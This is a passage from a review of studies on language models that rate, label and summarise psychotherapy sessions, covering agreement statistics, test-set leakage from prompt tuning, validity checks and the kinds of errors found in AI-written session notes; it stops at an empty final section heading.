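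The rating questions cover whether the feedback offers concrete suggestions, whether it is easy to read, and whether the rater would feel comfortable giving it to a supervisee. None directly covers whether the feedback is right about the session. If a therapist had spent ten minutes reviewing last week's homework, feedback advising them to review it could still earn a 5. The paper's conclusion describes the feedback as closely matching expert judgement, but no expert wrote feedback on these sessions for comparison. For a clinic that wants to know whether the advice has a sound basis, the kappa of 0.46 for the underlying ratings is more informative than the feedback score of 4.62.

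### When the test material shapes the prompt

Researchers often improve a prompt by studying the model's mistakes. If they then measure agreement on the same material, the result is likely to be too high. *Exploring the application of large language models in coding the experiencing scale*, published in April 2026, allows a rough estimate of how large this error can be. The researchers took 79 transcripts from the scale's training manual and removed the therapists' words. Four OpenAI models then gave each transcript a typical score and a peak score between 1 and 7, which the researchers compared with the expert scores in the manual.

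The researchers first tested GPT-4o with no examples in the prompt. They then added the transcripts it had rated least accurately, along with the correct scores, and removed those transcripts from the test. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for typical scores was 0.55 with no examples, 0.47 with three and 0.77 with seven.

The examples may have improved the model's ratings, but dropping the worst-rated transcripts from the test also raises agreement by itself. The researchers' preferred set-up, o3-mini with five examples, had ICCs of 0.68 for typical scores and 0.71 for peak scores. Its peak scores were off by an average of 0.69 points over 74 transcripts, compared with 0.82 points over all 79 for o3-mini without examples. The total errors were therefore about 51 and 65 points. If the five transcripts removed from the test had been off by 2.7 points each, their removal would account for the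 entire improvement.

Results also varied between tests of the same model. GPT-4o with seven examples had an ICC of 0.77 for typical scores, but only 0.57 when the researchers tested it again in the next phase. That drop is twice the largest difference they found between the four models.

The models may also have been trained on the answers. The transcripts and their scores come from a published manual, and OpenAI's training data could include the manual or texts that quote it. The researchers raise this possibility and say that their figures do not show how the models would perform on other transcripts. It seems unlikely that the models had memorised all the scores, because they should then have done better than 0.50 to 0.65 without examples, but partial familiarity is much harder to rule out. The manual's transcripts are also meant to teach the scale, so they are probably clearer cases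 than ordinary sessions would provide. Testing the models on new transcripts rated by experts would address both problems, and the researchers report that such a study is under way.

Ali, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts*, also refined their prompts on their test material, but then tried the system on a second set. The system, AutoMISC, divides each turn into utterances and labels them with the Motivational Interviewing Skills Code. The first test set was 821 utterances from 10 conversations about giving up smoking, in which the clients were people and the counsellor was a chatbot. Four students labelled the utterances and resolved their disagreements with help from experienced clinicians. The best model, GPT-4.1, assigned the correct code to 68% of counsellor utterances, using 19 codes, and to 76%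 of client utterances, using 17.

The second set contained 1,924 utterances from a collection of high- and low-quality counselling sessions, and had a more even mix of codes than the first. The best set-up was 46% accurate on counsellor codes and 80% accurate on client codes. Accuracy on counsellor codes may have fallen from 68% partly because the team had refined the prompts on the first set. The mix of codes also matters, since a test set full of common, easy codes produces high accuracy.

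Macro F1 is less sensitive to the mix of codes because it is the average of the F1 scores for each code, so a rare code counts as much as a common one. For counsellor codes, it fell less steeply than accuracy, from 0.42 to 0.35. For client codes, it fell from 0.41 to 0.32 even though accuracy rose. These scores are low, which means GPT-4.1 did poorly on many of the rarer codes in both sets.

### Visible behaviour and inferred states

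Kumar and colleagues found that experts and models agree best about behaviour that is visible in the text. Evidence from therapy sessions partly supports this. AutoMISC first sorts utterances into broad groups, such as questions, and then picks an exact code, such as an open or a closed question. GPT-4.1 chose the right group for 82% of counsellor utterances, out of six groups, and for 88% of client utterances, out of three (talk in favour of change, talk against it, and neutral talk). Recognising a question takes less judgement than deciding what kind of question it is, but having fewer labels to choose from also makes mistakes less likely.

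Results for the ten categories that Pillai and colleagues used are more mixed. Balanced accuracy was 0.87 for social skills training, which includes items such as whether the client took part in a role play, and 0.71 for homework. It was only 0.55 for guided discovery, in which the therapist asks questions that help clients examine their own assumptions, and 0.53 for collaboration. These results fit the pattern, but balanced accuracy was also only 0.54 for asking the client for feedback, which the researchers had classed as explicitly observable.

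The exception may arise because a therapist also gets the point for appropriately leaving out a step. If the therapist never asked for feedback, the rater has to decide whether the session called for it, and can't do that by finding a particular sentence in the transcript.

Some category results are too uncertain to interpret. Interpersonal effectiveness had a balanced accuracy of 0.78, with a confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.96. Its items include whether the therapist avoided ridiculing the client, so 0s were presumably rare. If a category had only four 0s among its 180 ratings, balanced accuracy would rise by 12.5 percentage points if the model labeled one more of them correctly.

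Emotions offer a better comparison because the same people can rate several of them in the same utterances. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* (November 2026), Chen, Jin and colleagues scored 1,610 real therapy sessions for empathy, rapport, self-disclosure and nine emotions. Before relying on the scores, they compared a sample with ratings by trained students. For emotions, they used 450 client utterances and six raters. The ICC between model and students was about 0.80 for anger, disgust and enjoyment, which people often put into words, 0.71 for fear and 0.66 for depression.

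Part of that difference depends on the model. The researchers first used GPT-4o-mini, whose ICCs were 0.45 for fear, 0.47 for anxiety and 0.49 for depression. After comparing six models with the same prompts, they switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash for emotions, and the ICC for every emotion was then above 0.65. The gain is somewhat inflated because they chose Gemini using the same utterances on which they reported its agreement. Still, the ICC for fear rose by 0.25, so the earlier result was not poor only because fear is hard to read from a transcript.

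Rapport is an exception to this pattern. It had the highest ICC in the study, at 0.81, even though no single sentence shows that two people trust each other. The raters judged longer segments of conversation, which gave them and the model more evidence.

Model scores were less accurate in an earlier study of a closely related label, the working alliance. In *Understanding the Therapeutic Relationship between Counselors and Clients in Online Text-based Counseling* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024), three people who had helped write the scoring guidelines rated 79 real text-message counselling sessions. The intraclass correlations between raters were 0.65 to 0.76 for agreement on goals, agreement on tasks, and emotional bond. GPT-4's scores correlated at about 0.50 with the human ratings, according to *Artificial Authority*, a review by Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026).

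That result is now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced GPT-4. The study's finding about instructions is more relevant today. Detailed guidelines for each score raised the correlations by 24% on average, and by 76% for GPT-4's ratings of whether client and counsellor liked each other.

A newer study of the alliance also lacks a comparison with experts. In *Automated Working Alliance Assessment in Psychological Counseling Using Gemini and XGBoost*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash score dialogues from books and blogs, then trained a smaller program to predict those scores, so the program's accuracy measures how well it imitates Gemini. Students rated some dialogues, but on a three-point scale, while Gemini used a seven-point scale.

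Defence mechanisms require more inference than any of these labels. They are mostly unconscious ways of avoiding distress, such as denial, repression or humour. Antichi (2026) used the first two sessions of one American woman's psychoanalysis, which began in 1982. Two clinicians and two models, ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, independently coded each session, choosing from 12 defences. The ICC for how often each defence occurred was 0.72 between the clinicians in the first session and 0.95 in the second. Between the models, it was 0.40 and 0.05.

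In the first session, each clinician found repression once, while ChatGPT found it five times and Gemini four. One clinician found humour six times and the other three times, while ChatGPT found it once and Gemini twice. The clinicians' agreement on repression suggests that the label is not entirely subjective, at least among people who have the same training and have practised together on other transcripts.

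The clinicians then reviewed the models' answers with a supervisor. They accepted 21 of the 49 defences that only the models had named and rejected the other 28. The final list of 79 defences consisted of these 21, the 31 that both had found, and the 27 that only the clinicians had found. The clinicians' original list contained 58 of the 79, and the models' list contained 52. Scoring the models only against the clinicians' original list would have counted the 21 accepted answers as errors.

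But in this second review, the clinicians knew which suggestions came from a model, and accepting a plausible suggestion is easier than thinking of it. Finding out whether the same proportions hold elsewhere would require data from more than one patient.

### Real sessions and sessions written for the test

The highest agreement comes from a study in which most sessions had no human client or therapist. In *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment in Motivational Interviewing*, Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues (2026) had one model play a therapist and another a client for ten exchanges. They instructed the therapist model to behave like a novice, an intermediate or an expert. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite then scored the transcripts on forms derived from standard fidelity scales. For motivational interviewing, its average scores on a five-point scale were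 1.18 for novices, 1.75 for intermediates and 3.57 for experts. Scores for CBT rose in the same order.

Sixteen people scored 10 selected transcripts for each therapy. Three were physicians with experience of both therapies, and the other 13 came from an online recruitment site, where the stated requirement was English as a first language. The ICC between Gemini and the average of all 16 was 0.96 for motivational interviewing and 0.93 for CBT. The median ICC between each person and the average of the other 15 was 0.94 for motivational interviewing and 0.88 for CBT. By this comparison, Gemini agreed with the panel at least as well as a typical member did.

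The human raters' figures are also high, probably because the sessions differed so much. When the 16 people scored the same item in the same motivational interviewing session, their scores had an average standard deviation of 0.55 points, and the ICC for a single rater was 0.87. Together, these two values imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 points between items and sessions, which is large on a five-point scale.

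If the therapists in a clinic differed half as much and the raters were just as careful, the ICC for a single rater would drop to about 0.62. Agreement is therefore impressive when transcripts range from terrible to excellent, but a supervisor rarely needs help telling those apart. Supervisors have more use for distinctions between trainees who are all reasonably competent.

Kamaleddin and colleagues also tested their system on 133 transcripts from AnnoMI, a public collection of motivational interviewing videos. The labels of high or low quality came from information about the videos, not from expert ratings of the transcripts. The system labelled 91.7% of the sessions correctly, but 110 of the 133 were high-quality, so labelling every session "high" would have been 83% accurate. The published figures imply that the system labelled 104 of the 110 high-quality sessions and 18 of the 23 low-quality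 ones correctly, giving a balanced accuracy of 0.86, which is still good for such a coarse distinction.

These sessions are also shorter than everyday therapy. They have ten exchanges, or 20 turns, while the hour-long sessions in the study by Pillai and colleagues averaged about 180 turns. In a session that long, the evidence for one item could be a single remark among many pages of other talk.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked in one table

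Ranking scores such as 0.96 and 0.46 in a single list could be misleading, so the table below leaves them out and shows what each one is based on.

| Study | Conversations | Who rated them | Amount rated | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillai and colleagues | Real CBT for psychosis | Two supervisors | 30 sessions | Kappa, balanced accuracy |
| *Exploring the application of large language models in coding the experiencing scale* | Transcripts from a manual | The manual's experts | 79 transcripts | ICC |
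| Chen and colleagues | Real therapy of various kinds | Trained students, three or six per item | 50 to 450 utterances or 200 segments per type of label | ICC for averaged ratings |
| Ali and colleagues, first set | Smokers talking to a chatbot | Students guided by clinicians | 821 utterances | Accuracy, macro F1 |
| Kamaleddin and colleagues | Sessions written by models | Three physicians, 13 online recruits | 10 sessions per therapy | ICC |
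| Antichi | One real psychoanalysis | Two clinicians per session | Two sessions | ICC for counts |

Converting these measures into one another requires the raw ratings. Even two summaries of one study can give different impressions. *Empirical Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, a February 2026 preprint by Chen, Jin and colleagues, summarised the match between model and students as an average correlation of 0.66. The journal article's abstract reports ICCs of 0.60 to 0.81 and describes them as good to excellent, but the correlations in the article's results also average 0.66.

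Much of the contrast arises because the article's ICCs are for averaged ratings. For rapport, the ICC among the students was 0.72 for the average of six students' ratings, which by the Spearman-Brown formula corresponds to only 0.30 for one student's. The ICC of 0.81 between the model and the students also seems to be for an average. If it is for the average of two sets of ratings, the model's and the panel's, the formula gives 0.68 for a single set, which is also the correlation that the article reports for rapport. The reference standard also affected agreement in the synthetic sessions, where the same Gemini scores for CBT had an ICC of 0.93 with the panel's average but between 0.67 and 0.95 with its individual members.

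Chen and colleagues chose a sample of utterances with roughly balanced labels, so that rare ones would appear often enough to test. Balancing the labels spreads the scores out more than an ordinary session would, and a wider spread tends to raise an ICC.

The number of ratings or sessions can overstate how much evidence a study provides. The supervisors' 1,800 ratings cover 30 sessions. The 79 sessions in the older study of the working alliance came from eight clients and four counsellors, and the defence study has one patient. Many ratings of a few people give precise estimates for those people but not for others. Estimates from small sets of utterances are also imprecise. Chen and colleagues checked each kind of empathic response on 50 utterances. For expressions of warmth or concern, the correlation between model and students was 0.63. If the 50 utterances were independent, the 95% confidence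 interval would run from about 0.43 to 0.77.

Comparing the model's agreement with people to the agreement among those people, within each study, avoids some of these difficulties. By this measure, models did about as well as the students and the mostly online panel, but worse than the supervisors of real CBT and the clinicians who looked for defence mechanisms. This could mean that models match people with little clinical training but do not yet match experts. Chen and colleagues warn that their figures should not be read as agreement with clinicians.

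The evidence does not establish that explanation because the studies differ in too many other ways. The supervisors rated hour-long sessions and were compared with a small model. The students rated single utterances and short segments, and some of their comparisons were with a stronger model. A study in which experienced supervisors rated the same utterances as the students could separate the effect of expertise from these other differences.

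## Whether matching experts shows that the right thing is measured

If a better model matched both supervisors in the study by Pillai and colleagues on every item, a clinic could use it to score sessions as they would. But the clinic still wouldn't know whether the scores measure how well therapists deliver CBT, because both supervisors might misread the same items or judge something slightly different from what the scale is meant to measure. The claims that a model gives the same answer every time, that it agrees with experts, and that it measures the quality named on the scale are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence.

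### Consistent answers and correct answers

*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025) tested how consistently models label habits of biased thinking, such as concluding from one failed interview that no job will ever come. It used 2,530 written messages to therapists, not therapy sessions. In an earlier study, two people agreed on only 33.7% of the messages that both labelled. GPT-4 labelled every message five times, and agreement across the five runs was 0.78 by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

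The 0.78 does not show that GPT-4 was better than the two people, because it is corrected for chance and their figure is a raw percentage. More importantly, all five runs of the model share its misunderstandings, so the procedure is closer to asking one clinician the same question five times than to using five raters.

Consistency also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's answers. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced kappa from 0.78 to 0.73 for GPT-4 and from 0.63 to 0.52 for GPT-4o. A lower temperature makes a model give the same answer more often, whether or not that answer is correct.

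A model can give the same wrong answer every time. In one message, a mother wrote that her five-year-old daughter was hearing voices and thought somebody at school had called her stupid. When prompted for the main distortion, GPT-4 at the lower temperature labelled it "personalization" (taking undue responsibility for events) in all five runs, while all five GPT-4o runs classified the message as having no distortion. These answers contradict each other, so at least one model was wrong every time, and their consistency doesn't show which.

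Sharma and colleagues also trained one smaller model on GPT-4's labels and another on the human labels. The first predicted the main distortion better, with a weighted F1 of 0.56 compared with 0.38. However, they tested each model on labels from the same source as its training labels, so the result shows only that GPT-4's labels are easier to predict. A rule that marked every message containing "always" as overgeneralization would produce labels that are even easier to predict. The researchers describe reliability as a first step towards validity. They add that many messages describe events without stating a distorted thought, and that a therapist would ask more questions before choosing a label.

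### Agreement that comes from a shared mistake

Experts and models can agree because they make the same mistake. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons*, describes a study in which Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT and human raters judge romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. ChatGPT's ratings correlated between 0.21 and 0.35 with the human ratings, but both correlated only about 0.12 with whether the couples later exchanged contact details. Both ChatGPT and the human raters took negative wording as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction.

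Two clinicians and a model could likewise agree that the client in the invented session feels rejected only because their interpretations all rest on the assumption that "it's fine" hides hurt.

A shortcut that leads to the right labels can still do harm, because it will stop working when the usual link between the wording and the quality breaks. Pita cites an experiment by McCoy and colleagues on older language models, which had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. The models tended to answer yes when the sentences shared most of their words. On test cases written so that this shortcut gave the wrong answer, their accuracy fell below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing and 97% for expert annotators. In therapy, the link could break if therapists learned that mentioning homework raises their scores.

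As a remedy, Pita proposes splitting a quality into the parts its theory requires, asking a yes-or-no question about each, tying every answer to a passage in the text, and combining the answers by a stated rule. For rejection, one question might be whether the client describes being overlooked, and another whether the client minded. The invented client describes being overlooked but does not make clear whether they minded, so a checker could see that the label "feels rejected" lacks a basis. Pita acknowledges that a visible chain of reasoning can still be wrong, and has not yet demonstrated the full method.

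### Scores that ought to differ between sessions

Researchers can test a scale without expert labels if they know in advance which sessions should score higher. Pillai and colleagues made two such predictions. One was that CBT sessions would score higher than supportive sessions in their separate trial, and they did. The trial had randomly assigned 13 participants to CBT and nine to the supportive treatment. One therapist delivered both treatments, so the difference in scores could not come from a difference between therapists.

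But a model could pass this test by reacting to topic words such as "homework", without recognising skill. Of the five skills the researchers compared, guided discovery is arguably the least tied to particular words, and it was the only one without a statistically significant difference. That fits the topic-word explanation, but it would also fit a therapist who asked good exploratory questions in both treatments, or a real difference that a trial with 22 participants was too small to detect.

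The other prediction was that scores for social skills training would rise in weeks 7 and 8, when the main dataset's treatment manual prescribes it. The average rose from 1.30 out of 6 in weeks 1 to 6 to about 3.22 in weeks 7 and 8. Because the comparison accounts for differences between clients, this rise is unlikely to be due to which clients stayed in therapy. But a count of the words "role play" would probably rise in the same weeks.

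The low scores in the early weeks are harder to explain than the rise. The scale also gives the point for an appropriate omission, so a therapist who follows the manual and leaves social skills training until week 7 should score well on those items from the start. An average of 1.30 suggests that the model was scoring whether the training took place rather than fidelity.

The supervisors probably scored these items much as the model did. If they had given the points for appropriate omission, the model would have missed most of those points, and its balanced accuracy for social skills training could not have been as high as 0.87. The model's scores may therefore closely match the supervisors' scores while both measure something other than what the scale's rules describe. This mismatch could also affect feedback. The system's suggestions target low-scoring skills, so it could advise a therapist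 in week 2 to start training that the manual schedules for week 7.

A stricter test would keep the topic constant and vary the skill. Researchers could write two versions of a homework review that mention homework equally often. In one, the therapist asks what the client learned from the exercise, and in the other, the therapist only confirms that the client did it. A model that measures skill should score the first version higher.

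### Scores that ought to match other measures

Researchers can also compare a model's scores with questionnaires that patients and therapists complete. Eberhardt and colleagues did this with a scale for patient engagement, using 1,131 sessions from 155 patients. ChatGPT wrote 120 candidate questions based on a published theory of engagement, and a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered them for each segment of every transcript. The researchers kept eight questions. Patients with higher scores on these reported more motivation for therapy (a correlation of 0.41) and fewer symptoms at session 25 (−0.30).

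The researchers had chosen the eight questions partly for their correlations with the same questionnaires, which would inflate the results. To correct for this, they repeatedly selected questions using two-thirds of the patients and tested them on the remaining third. The associations with motivation and symptoms remained, though the 95% confidence interval for symptoms only just excluded zero. In sessions where patients scored above their own average, they also reported coping better with their problems, which a stable trait such as talkativeness cannot explain.

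The association with symptoms is weaker evidence about whether engagement helps patients recover. The analysis accounted for differences between therapists, but apparently not for how severe each patient's initial symptoms were. Patients who begin with milder symptoms may find it easier to engage and also have fewer symptoms later.

The eight questions are meant to reflect a single underlying quality. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures how far the correlations between them depart from that assumption, and it should be no higher than 0.08. It was 0.108 in the full sample and 0.135 in patients whose data the researchers had not used to select the questions. The other fit measures were acceptable, and Eberhardt and colleagues note that RMSEA can exaggerate misfit in simple models with moderate samples.

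The wording of the questions may be another cause. Three of them ask how consistently the patient completes homework, how motivated the patient is to complete it, and how accountable the patient is for it. Answers to such similar questions correlate more strongly than a general quality such as engagement would predict. The similar wording also helps explain the scale's very high internal consistency of 0.95, which shows that the questions get similar answers but not what the answers measure.

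Most of the other questions also concern work between sessions, so "homework effort" might be a better name for the scale. If the scale measures that, its scores should correlate more strongly with therapists' ratings of the patient's effort between sessions than with other ratings, but the correlation was 0.39 with between-session effort and 0.41 with the therapist's rating of the alliance. The model's answers to all the questions may reflect a general impression of a good patient.

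Comparing a score with both matching and non-matching measures can reveal such a general impression. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* uses this check on diary entries rather than therapy sessions. Models rated several kinds of psychological problem, and their ratings correlated most strongly with people's own reports of the same problem. The average correlation for matching pairs was 0.42 for differences between people and 0.28 for day-to-day changes within a person.

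A comparison with word counts can test the topic-word explanation more directly. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Estimate Clinically Relevant Psychological Constructs* (Abdou, Sahi and colleagues, 2025) studied text-message therapy with 3,727 clients. It measured psychological distance, or viewing a bad situation as if from outside, which earlier research had estimated by counting pronouns and verb tenses. Llama 3.1 70B instead rated each message from 1 to 5, and its ratings were better than the word counts for modelling how clients' language relates to their symptoms. The model tended to rate longer messages higher, but controlling for length did not change the significance of the results.

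The model was therefore doing more than counting pronouns or words. However, it might have been detecting distress instead of distance. A client who writes in despair will seem less distanced and will also report more symptoms, so a model that rated despair instead of distance would pass this test. To rule this out, researchers would need messages from equally distressed clients that differ in distance.

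### Replacing the coder changes the measurement

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Coders in Psychological Assessment*, Pimentel and Meyer (2026) argue that the decades of research behind many therapy scales may not support a model's scores on the same scales. A coder is part of the process that turns what people say into numbers, so replacing human coders with a model changes the measurement. The earlier evidence concerns scores that people produced, so Pimentel and Meyer want researchers to show that the model's scores also relate to other measures as they should.

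They demonstrate this on the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots. GPT-4.1 Mini marked which responses had morbid content, such as a butterfly with a broken wing. On single responses, its kappa with trained assessors was 0.72 to 0.74, compared with 0.81 for students and 0.90 for experienced coders in earlier research. Agreement on each person's total was much higher, with an ICC of 0.94 to 0.95. The model's totals also correlated with questionnaire scales of distress about as strongly as the assessors' totals did, averaging 0.66 and 0.61 respectively.

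In this case the old evidence carried over, at least for one code and 84 people. The researchers already knew that the correlations were strong in the subgroup these people came from. The subgroup is therefore good for checking whether a model preserves a known relationship, but a poor basis for estimating how strong the relationship is elsewhere. The model's slightly higher correlations also don't show that it is the better coder, because distress is related to morbid content but is not the same thing.

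The argument is weaker when a model and human coders agree almost perfectly, since identical scores would have identical correlations with everything else. Pimentel and Meyer accept this and say that comparisons with outside measures become decisive when agreement is modest. Pillai and colleagues found a kappa of 0.46, which is clearly modest. Even if earlier studies had linked supervisors' scores on their scale to patients' recovery, the model's scores might not show that link.

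Changing the prompt can also change what is measured, so evidence for one prompt is weak evidence for another. Pita gives an example from research on moral language, in which GPT-4 labeled appeals to authority in online comments. When the prompt covered each moral value separately, the model found about 15% of the comments that human coders had marked. When the prompt listed all the values together, the model marked far too many comments, and only 13 to 19% of its labels were correct.

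### What label errors do to research findings

Researchers often want labels so they can relate them to other variables. Chen and colleagues, for example, used model scores to study how therapists' behaviour relates to what clients disclose and feel. Errors in the scores carry over into such findings.

Suppose a model's empathy scores correlate 0.66 with therapists' true empathy, and true empathy correlates 0.40 with clients' improvement. If the errors in the scores are unrelated to improvement, the scores will correlate with improvement at only about 0.66 × 0.40, or 0.26. A study would need about 47 sessions for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.40 at the usual 5% significance level, but about 110 for one of 0.26.

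Errors that are related to the outcome can push the result in either direction. With the same numbers, the formula is:

observed correlation = 0.66 × 0.40 + 0.75 × (correlation between error and outcome)

The 0.75 is the weight of error in the scores, calculated as the square root of 1 − 0.66². Suppose the model gives higher empathy scores when clients are articulate, and articulate clients also improve more. If the errors then have a correlation of 0.2 with improvement, the observed correlation is 0.41, which is almost exactly right, but only by luck. If the errors have a correlation of −0.2 with improvement, the observed correlation is 0.11. At −0.4, it is −0.04, and empathy appears useless or slightly harmful.

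Even a highly accurate annotator can lead a study to the wrong result. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a drug study with 10,000 patient records in which the true effect on side effects was 1.0. An annotator that was 85% accurate and made random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two others were about 94% accurate, but each tended to miss side effects in one of the two treatment groups. Their estimates were further off, at 0.37 and 1.43.

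Yang and Wang also reanalysed a real trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American schoolchildren. Human graders' scores for the children's essays had given an effect of 0.44. When eight language models scored the essays instead, the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. Gemma-3-27B came closest to the original effect, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.65 with the human ones, compared with 0.73 for the model that correlated best. Agreement with human raters was therefore a poor way to choose a model for this analysis.

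*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports a similar problem across many text-labelling tasks. The best models led to wrong statistical conclusions about a third of the time, and the risk was no lower for tasks on which human annotators agreed well.

Errors can also depend on who is speaking, as Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao found in interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts (*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, 2023). According to Pita, the errors varied with the interviewees' characteristics for ten of the 19 codes. For low educational ambition, the errors alone could have reversed the apparent difference between refugees and hosts. The models date from 2023 and newer ones may do better, but an overall agreement score would not show whether they do.

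To find such errors, researchers need expert ratings from every group they plan to compare. Pillai and colleagues had no expert ratings from their trial of CBT and supportive therapy. If their model gives credit for homework whenever a therapist mentions it, its errors favour the CBT sessions and exaggerate the difference between the two treatments.

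## How errors in session summaries are found and counted

A researcher can check a label by comparing it with an expert's label for the same utterance. A summary is harder to check because it makes many claims in new wording and leaves out most of the session. Reviewers have to decide what counts as an error and whether to count errors by topic, sentence or note, and these decisions can change whether the same summary looks good or bad.

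### Types of error

The client in the invented session said, "I stopped going to the group. It's fine. I don't think anyone noticed." A summary could misreport this in at least five ways.

| Error | Wording in the summary | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | "Client plans to return to the group next week." | The client mentioned no such plan. |
| Omission | "Client says things are fine." | The client's report of leaving the group is missing. |
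| Distortion | "Client left the group because nobody noticed them there." | The client gave no reason for leaving and was talking about whether anyone noticed the absence. |
| Wrong speaker | "Therapist said that leaving the group was fine." | The client said it. |
| Inference written as fact | "Client feels rejected by the group." | This is one possible reading of what the client said. |

Many researchers use "hallucination" for anything in a summary that the session does not support. The term covers fabrications and many distortions, but studies differ on which errors count.

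Distortions can be hard to spot because they reuse material from the session. In one of the simulated psychiatric interviews by Gülegen and colleagues, the software wrote that the patient took mirtazapine, an antidepressant, for sleep problems. He did take it and mentioned falling asleep more easily, but his psychiatrist had prescribed it for depression. A reviewer who searched the transcript for "mirtazapine" and "sleep" would have found both words and could have missed the error.

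It can also be unclear whether a clinical term translates what the patient said or adds to it. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight psychiatrists who had tried a note-writing tool with simulated patients. One had asked a patient, "could you hear any voices", and the note read "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist was pleased with the wording, but the researchers worry that it could imply an assessment that never took place. The note is a fair translation if the patient answered no, but the same words would be a fabrication if the psychiatrist had never asked, and a later reader could not tell the difference.

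### Why omissions take more work to find

A reviewer can check for fabrications one sentence at a time by looking for the passage in the transcript that supports each sentence. Because nothing in the summary points to an omission, the reviewer has to go through the whole session to find one and judge whether each missing detail belonged in the summary.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check GPT-4's notes on mock consultations with general practitioners against the transcripts for hallucinations, and the transcripts against the notes for omissions. The notes averaged 29 sentences and the transcripts 110, so the search for omissions covered almost four times as many sentences. A full therapy session is usually longer than these consultations, which widens the gap.

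Deciding what belongs in the summary may also require knowledge from outside the session. A reviewer who has only this transcript may not know whether the invented client left a relapse-prevention group or a choir. Leaving a relapse-prevention group could be the most important event of the client's week, while a summary could reasonably omit leaving a choir.

Some templates make gaps easier to see. The psychiatrists in Dubai tried a tool that wrote "not done" beside topics it did not find in the consultation, such as the patient's forensic history. A clinician who remembers discussing a topic marked "not done" will notice the mistake more easily than if the note had left the topic out. This only works for topics the template lists, and a template is unlikely to list a group that the client stopped attending.

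### Why there is no single correct summary

Summaries of the same session can differ without containing errors, because readers need different information. A therapist preparing for the next session may want to know that the client left the group. A supervisor may care more about how the therapist responded, and an insurer about symptoms and treatment goals.

In *Exploring the Efficacy of Large Language Models in Summarizing Mental Health Counseling*, Adhikary, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) prepared three reference summaries for each of 191 counselling sessions from public sources such as YouTube: one on symptoms and history, one on how the therapist drew out the client's concerns, and one on reflection. They then scored summaries from 11 models by how closely they matched the references, partly with ROUGE, a family of measures that count shared words and phrases.

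Counting the words a summary shares with a reference is an unreliable test of correctness, because a correct summary may share few of them and one that reverses the meaning may share most. The model MentalLlama matched the references best on single words for all three kinds of summary. But when five psychiatrists and psychologists rated the three leading models on six qualities, another model, Mistral, scored at least as high as MentalLlama on every one.

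*TN-Eval*, by Shah, Xu and colleagues (2025), reports a similar problem with therapy notes. When notes from six models were scored on how many single words they shared with a therapist's note, all six models scored between 39 and 41 out of 100. The researchers attribute this to standard phrases such as "the client reports", which appear in nearly every note whether or not the rest is accurate. Reviewers therefore learn more by comparing a summary with the session itself.

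### Checking against a list of items

Gülegen and colleagues used a list of 209 yes-or-no items that a psychiatric admission report might cover, such as whether the patient smokes or has visual hallucinations. A rater used recordings of the six interviews to determine which items applied in each. The rater then checked two reports on each interview against the same list, one by the physician who conducted it and one by software that uses GPT-4. Items in the recording but missing from the report counted as omissions, and items found only in the report counted as unsupported additions. A second rater also checked the reports, and the two raters' agreement had an average kappa of 0.80.

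The software missed an average of 33.5 items per interview, while the physicians missed 6.3. It also added an average of 13.2 unsupported items, compared with the physicians' 7.0. With only six interviews, that second difference could be due to chance. One of the four researchers works for the company that develops the software, so a bias against it seems unlikely.

The researchers report an accuracy of 0.78 for the software and 0.94 for the physicians. The published error counts and F1 scores imply that only about 60 of the 209 items applied in a typical interview, so a blank report would have had an accuracy of about 0.71, not far below the software's. The same figures imply that the software found slightly less than half of the items that applied, while the physicians found about 90%.

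The software recorded family history perfectly but did badly on psychopathology (the description of the patient's mood, thinking and perception), where its F1 score was 0.50 and the physicians' was 0.94. For one patient, the physician recorded passive death wishes without suicidal thoughts or plans, while the software wrote "Suicidality is present." A clinician who read only the software's version might respond quite differently.

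The recording also showed that one physician had wrongly written that a patient remembered all three words in a memory test. The software reported this result correctly. If the researchers had used the physician's report as the reference standard, they would have counted the software's correct statement as an error.

A list of expected items makes omissions easier to find because the rater knows what to look for, but it doesn't help find omissions of anything not on the list. Simply counting omissions also gives a missed case of hay fever the same weight as a missed wish to die. Lists suit admission interviews, which cover much the same topics with every patient, better than therapy sessions, which are less predictable.

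Shah and colleagues worked with five therapists to write a list of items for therapy notes in the SOAP format, which has sections for the subjective (the client's account), the objective (the therapist's observations), the assessment and the plan. Thirteen therapists and several models then wrote notes on 50 short conversations from AnnoMI, a collection of motivational interviewing videos. Nine other therapists evaluated the human notes and those by two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large 2, which newer models have since replaced. The human notes covered 29.5% of the listed items, Llama's 39.7% and Mistral's 38.1%.

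The measure the researchers call completeness records which items appeared in a note, not how much of the session the note left out. To save time, reviewers marked the items without comparing the note with the transcript. A note therefore lost credit for not mentioning last week's homework even if nobody had mentioned it in the session, and a model could gain credit by inventing a plan. Llama's notes described future interventions in 83% of cases, compared with 39% for the therapists' notes, but checking these plans against the conversations gave a very different impression.

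### Checking sentence by sentence

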